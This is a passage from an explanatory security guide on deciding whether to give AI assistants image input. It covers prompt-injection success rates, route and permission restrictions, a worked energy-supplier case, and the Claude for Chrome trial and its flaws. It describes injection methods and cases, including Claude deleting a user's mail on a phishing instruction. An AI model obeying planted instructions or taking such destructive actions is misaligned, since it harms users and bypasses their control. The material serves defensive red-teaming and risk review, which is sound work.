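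How much effort a filter adds for an attacker depends on what the attacker can learn. In *Repeat-After-Me*, about one query in 2,500 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. A filter that caught nine in ten successful pictures would reduce that to about one in 25,000, if the attacker learned nothing from the pictures it caught. That is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to search for a working picture on the live service, but a much smaller one for an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the product.

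Since the best image defence in *Repeat-After-Me* varied between models, a company has to test its own combination of model and defence and count the false alarms. If a mail assistant receives 5,000 harmless pictures a day and a filter flags 1% of them, someone has to review the 50 flagged pictures each day or customers will lose them.

Training has a similar limit. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect models against new ones. In older work on image recognition, models became more robust when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an automated attacker, which appears closer to that method and may help explain the model's better results. Willison doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon and prefers the Rule of Two in the meantime.

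### When a restriction misses a route

Turning a capability off in one place may leave it running in another. Suppose the mail assistant's harness stops passing pictures to the model, but its document-search tool still extracts text from scanned attachments. A hostile instruction in a scanned attachment then reaches the model as ordinary text, with nothing to show that it came from a picture. In the Comet browser, an instruction reached the assistant in much the same way, when software extracted it from a screenshot.

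A red team can test whether any part of a system still reads images after image reading is turned off, rather than relying on the setting. The team can put a harmless, unusual phrase in a picture, turn image reading off, and ask the assistant about the attachment in several ways. If the phrase appears in an answer, some part of the system still reads images. The team should repeat the test for previews, search indexes and any tool that converts files.

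The routes through which an assistant can act need the same check. Zingrillo and colleagues tested attacks that moved a forbidden action from a website to a tool, or from a tool to a website. COBRA stopped all 72 attacks when both routes shared the same limits, but all 72 succeeded without the shared limits. A company that blocks the assistant's "send mail" tool also has to consider whether the assistant can open webmail in a browser.

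Timing can cause the same kind of failure. An agent may need permission to contact a bank during one step and a travel site during the next. COBRA blocked all ten attacks that used permissions that should have expired between steps, but all ten succeeded when the researchers turned off the part that removes old permissions. Any restriction that changes during a session should have a test for the moment after the change.

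### Additions that make attacks harder

Adding a capability can also help the defender. In the Ghostcommit attack, commercial review tools missed instructions to steal secrets that were hidden in a picture, while a reviewer that could read pictures caught nearly all of them. Reading pictures does add an attack path, because the reviewer now takes in untrusted input. But if the reviewer can only pass or hold a proposed change, the worst a hostile picture can do is get its own change passed. The company would then be about as exposed as it was without the reviewer, unless people had come to rely on it and stopped checking changes themselves.

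The same reviewer would add much more risk if it could also edit code or read the project's passwords. It needs image input and very little else, so the principle of least privilege applies here too.

A structured interface can also make an agent less dependent on screenshots. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this with approved descriptions of the operations that two websites, GitLab and Reddit, offer. The agent still used the screen, but the descriptions let COBRA identify what each outgoing request would do. Of 19 attacks that tried to make an unauthorised request, 14 stayed on the website the user had asked for. All 14 succeeded when COBRA checked only the site's address, and none did when it also had the description.

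In one of these attacks, a user asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the attacker had planted an instruction to add an access key to another project. Both actions used the same site, so a list of approved sites could not distinguish them. The description of permitted operations could, because posting a comment and adding a key are different operations. Two other attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted request, so no description of operations would have caught them.

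Tools with named functions offer a similar advantage over clicking, but their descriptions and results are untrusted if an outsider controls the tool. COBRA blocked 1,210 of 1,223 attacks that used poisoned tool descriptions. In the other 13, the agent made the call it was supposed to make, and the malicious server did something harmful with it. Under attack, the agent completed 79% of its legitimate tasks with COBRA, compared with 100% without it. The drop was mostly because the agent failed to produce a good plan.

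Someone also has to write and update the descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a program that drafts them by exploring a site. Its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. A person would have to review each draft and check it again when the site changed. Site owners could do this more reliably, but those who earn money from human visitors and advertising may see little reason to make their sites easier for agents.

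## Deciding on a request: a worked case

Before the test results arrive, a company should choose who will make the decision. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but it doesn't determine who accepts the remaining risk. That should be someone accountable for the customers and money at stake, such as the head of the business unit. A product manager knows best what the feature is worth, but is under pressure to meet a launch date.

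A short procedure could run as follows:

1. The product team writes the request. It states the expected benefit, who can supply the new input, what data the system can read, every exit, anything that persists, the exact model version and how to switch the capability off.
2. The red team compares the system before and after the change, attacks the product with and without the capability, and reports the cause of each weakness and who could fix it.
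3. The product team repairs or restricts the system, and the red team attacks it again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such rounds break-fix cycles. They warn that a mitigation can introduce new risks, so each round needs new attacks as well as the old ones.
4. The person who answers for the risk chooses a verdict and signs a record of its conditions.

| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Approve | The company could tolerate the worst result of every new attack path, even if attacks usually succeeded |
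| Approve with conditions | Restrictions close the serious paths and keep most of the benefit |
| Limited trial | The main unknown is how people will use the capability, and any harm during the trial would be small and reversible |
| Refuse | The company can't close a serious path without losing the purpose of the capability |

A change to anything in the record should trigger a new review. That includes a new model, tool or data source, a wider group of users, and the removal of an approval step. A newly published attack that applies to the product should also trigger a review. An expiry date helps too, because small changes can add up without anyone reporting them.

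### An energy supplier's request

Suppose an energy supplier has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends replies. Its product team wants the assistant to read attached images, which are mostly photographs of meters, bills and error messages. Staff handle those messages today. The supplier is invented, and the review rests on these assumptions:

- **Benefit.** Customers send 4,000 messages with images each month, and each takes staff five minutes, or 333 hours in total.
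- **Attacks.** Of those images, 200 are hostile. This is deliberately high, at one image in 20.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants another customer's account details sent to an address of the attacker's choice. The assistant can write to any address, because tenants sometimes ask it to copy in a landlord.
- **Success rates.** A hostile image succeeds 47% of the time with no defence. The rate is 6% if software first extracts the text from the image and marks it as untrusted. Both rates come from the tests of Claude Opus 4.7 by Chen and colleagues.

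The expected number of successful attacks each month is then

$$200\times 0.47=94\qquad\text{or}\qquad 200\times 0.06=12$$

The defence prevents 82 of the 94 thefts, but leaking 12 customers' details every month would still be a serious breach.

The supplier could instead stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses by having the harness send each reply only to the email address registered on the account. A hostile image might still cause the model to try another address, whether 94 times or 12, but the harness would block every attempt, so the expected number of thefts by this path would be zero.

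An attacker who is also a customer could try to have someone else's details sent to their own registered address, so the harness also has to limit lookups to the account that belongs to the sender's address. Forging a customer's address wouldn't help, since the reply would go to the real customer. Someone who had taken over a customer's mailbox could get that customer's details, but they could do so with a typed request as well, so image input adds little there.

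The text of the reply could still do harm. A customer might innocently forward an image that someone else made, and the assistant might respond with a link to a fake payment page. Because the link would come from the supplier's real address, it would be more convincing than ordinary phishing. The harness can remove any link that doesn't lead to the supplier's own site, but it can't catch every false statement, such as a promise of a refund.

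### Varying the numbers

Both success rates come from Chen and colleagues' scanned-document tests, which used one model in a different setting from this case. The 47% rate is for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the assistant, and the 6% rate is for one who hasn't adapted to the defence.

The table applies other results from the same study to the supplier's 200 hostile images.

| Model and attack | Success rate | Expected successes a month |
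|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt without a search | 4% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the defence | 6% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, with the same defence | 21% | 42 |
| GPT-5.5, wording that the search had found for another document | 30% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, after a search | 47% | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, wording from a library of earlier successes | 75% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a search | 85% | 170 |

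The library contains 32 phrasings based on attacks that had already worked. Using it without further optimisation raised the success rate from 32% to 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 4% to 6% on Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker with such a library might therefore need no search against some models.

The measured rate is also subject to sampling error. Six successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which would mean 4 to 25 thefts a month.

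The total also doesn't show how persistent each attacker is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The benchmark isn't specific to images, but its rates can illustrate the difference. At those rates, if 200 people each sent the supplier one hostile image, about nine would succeed. If two people each sent 100, only one might succeed, but each would have a 63% chance. An attacker who found a working image could also keep sending it until someone noticed.

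To expect less than one theft a year without restricting the assistant, the supplier would need the attack success rate to be below about 0.04%, because the assistant would receive 2,400 hostile images in that time. Demonstrating that rate would take about 7,200 failed attacks in a row. The restriction on recipients is much simpler to test, because the supplier only has to check whether the harness ever sends mail to an unregistered address.

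### The verdict

Each option gives up a different part of the benefit. The table adds three assumptions: 10% of the messages involve a landlord or a second account, 60% of the images show only a meter, and staff need one minute to check a draft reply.

| Option | Thefts a month | Staff hours saved, out of 333 | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse image input | 0 | 0 | The whole benefit |
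| Approve as requested | 94 | 333 | Nothing |
| Extract the text and mark it as untrusted | 12 | 333 | Possibly some accuracy, which the study did not report |
| Allow only the registered address and the sender's own account | 0 | 300 | Automatic replies that involve landlords or second accounts |
| Let an isolated model return only a meter reading | 0 | 200 | Help with bills and error messages |
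| Have staff approve each reply | Up to 94, less those that staff catch | 267 | Immediate replies |

The supplier should approve the request with conditions. Limiting recipients and accounts closes the path to theft and costs 33 of the 333 hours. The isolated model would give stronger protection against false replies, but it would cost another 100 hours. The conditions would be these:

- The harness, not the model, sets the recipient and limits account lookups. Both limits last for the whole conversation, because the image stays available to the model in later exchanges.
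- Replies contain no outside images, and no links except to the supplier's own site.
- The extraction step stays on. It no longer has to prevent theft, but it should reduce the number of misleading replies.
- Before release, the red team attacks the finished product, including with a script that takes the model's place and requests forbidden recipients and accounts.
- The supplier records every request that the harness refuses. After a few months, these records can help replace the borrowed success rates and the guess of 200 hostile images.
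- Staff can switch image reading off without stopping the assistant.

A supplier that received only 40 such messages a month would save little more than three hours, so refusing the request would be reasonable. If nearly every message had to be copied to a landlord, the restriction would make the feature pointless, and staff approval might be better.

A limited trial could show whether the assistant reads meters correctly, but even if no attack succeeded, that would be weak evidence of security. With 1% of the messages, the supplier would expect two hostile images a month. At a 6% success rate, both would fail in 88% of such months.

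### Anthropic's trial of Claude for Chrome

Anthropic chose a limited trial for a much broader capability. On 26 August 2025, it gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice.

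Anthropic had tested 123 cases across 29 attack scenarios, with the extension in an autonomous mode that skipped the usual confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. With the mitigations in place, Claude recognised the email as phishing. On four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields hidden in a page's code, the mitigations cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases in that set, so the zero is hard to interpret.

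Several restrictions did not depend on those rates. Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could grant or withdraw access to each site, and by default Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. The company sought trusted testers who didn't use their computers for safety-critical or sensitive work.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without fully reliable protection. The rate applied to the autonomous mode, which Anthropic did not recommend, so the default settings were probably safer. But Willison's objection still matters, because limiting a trial to 1,000 people reduces the number of possible victims but not the danger to each. If every tester had met one such attack in autonomous mode, about 112 of the 1,000 would have been harmed, compared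 with about 1,120 in a trial of 10,000.

Access reached 10,000 people within three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* lists the steps up to December 2025, many of which added capabilities as well as users.

| Date | Who had access | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue while the user is in another tab |
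| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the default model |
| 15 October | No change listed | Uploading images to websites, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the default model |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approval of a whole plan in advance |
| 18 December | All paid plans | Connection to Claude Code, and site controls for administrators |

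The release notes contain no attack rates for these steps. In November, Anthropic published new results and said the improvements had informed its decision to admit all Max subscribers. It also said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. The extension remained in beta until 26 August 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the full release. Claude could now act without approval for each step, while a classifier checked every action against the user's request.

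The published rates come from three different tests:

| Test | Model | Success rate without added safeguards | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% with the launch safeguards, 1.4% with the new ones |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
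| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The last three rows count only attacks that reached the model, since in some runs Claude never encountered the hostile instruction.

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 on the same 2026 attacks, which is good evidence of progress. More worryingly, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of late 2025 was 1.4% in one test and 16.7% in a later one. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method between the tests, so the change in attacks may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a customer who relied on the 1.4% figure could have underestimated the risk by a factor of 12.

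Anthropic has also relaxed one of the original restrictions. Claude still can't open adult or pirated content sites, but it can now open financial sites if it asks permission, according to the current help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The page reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test. It still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data.

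According to the same page, users are responsible for everything Claude does in their browsers. They therefore accept much of the remaining risk, although they know far less than Anthropic about how the tests worked. A company that adopts the extension should decide for itself how much risk to accept, and could use the administrator controls to allow only a few sites.

### How reviews go wrong

Reviewers can measure the model carefully and never examine the product around it. In March 2026, researchers disclosed ShadowPrompt, a flaw in Anthropic's extension. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any website could silently give Claude a prompt as if the user had typed it. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and a faulty component on one of them let an attacker run code there. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the component was another company's CAPTCHA, that neither flaw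 mattered alone, and that the extension had three million users.

Training Claude to distrust web pages would not have solved this, because the hostile prompt appeared to come from the user. The published attack rates would not have revealed it either, because the tests behind them put instructions in web content. The security firm LayerX found another flaw that let any other browser extension, even one with no special permissions, control Claude's extension. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that researchers bypassed Anthropic's first fix within a day, though both flaws are now closed.

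A red team has made this error if its records show that every test was a direct call to the model, because then nobody has tested the product. At the energy supplier, such tests might miss a preview tool that extracts text from each image and saves it in the customer's account notes. If an image contained a stranger's instruction, the assistant would later read it in those notes as if staff had written it.

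Reviews also go wrong when a company approves additions one at a time. Suppose that, three months after approving image input, the supplier considers letting the assistant credit up to 50 euros to an account. The reviewers test typed requests, find few problems and approve. No one tests whether an image can trigger a credit. If attackers sent 200 hostile images a month, the credits could cost 600 euros at a 6% success rate and 4,700 euros at 47%. The restriction on recipients would not help, because the attacker would want the money in their own account. An approval that leaves the previous addition out of its description of the assistant is a warning sign. The company would notice the missing test if it kept one current inventory for the whole product and recounted the attack paths with each request.

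Anthropic made a combination of this kind in Claude's browser extension in August 2026. Its *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes how browser sessions gained access to the connections and saved skills that customers use elsewhere in Claude. A single session can now include both a hostile web page and a company's connected documents. Anthropic also added a check on Claude's actions and kept the extension off by default for Enterprise customers. An administrator who approved the browser extension and the document connection separately should still review them together.

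A falling attack success rate on a fixed test set may only mean that the developers have learned to stop those particular attacks. On the test from the original Chrome trial, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without the extra safeguards, and Anthropic retired the test. The Japanese technology site @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 with its safeguards also scored 0.00% on that test, but 16.7% on the newer one.

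The newer test could become outdated in the same way. According to @IT, it has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and red-teamers wrote the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. The zero for Opus 5 therefore shows that the model and its safeguards resist attacks designed for an older model, but not what the same red-teamers could achieve after a few weeks with Opus 5. Old tests can still show whether a repaired weakness has returned, but each review also needs time for new attacks on the current product.

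Finally, a company may change the model and keep the old approval. The Chrome extension's default model changed twice in its first two months. In Anthropic's November test without added safeguards, 12.0% of attacks succeeded against Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. With the new safeguards, the order reversed, with 2.4% succeeding against Haiku 4.5 and 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5. These gaps are small and could be chance, but they illustrate why a team should test a new model together with the safeguards it will have in the product.

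If the energy supplier relied only on extracting and marking text, moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 could raise expected thefts from 12 to 42 a month without any change to its own software. An approval that names no model version, or names one the product no longer uses, is a sign of this error. With the limits on recipients and accounts in place, expected thefts would stay at zero after the switch. The supplier would still have to review the new model, because it might send customers more false or misleading replies.
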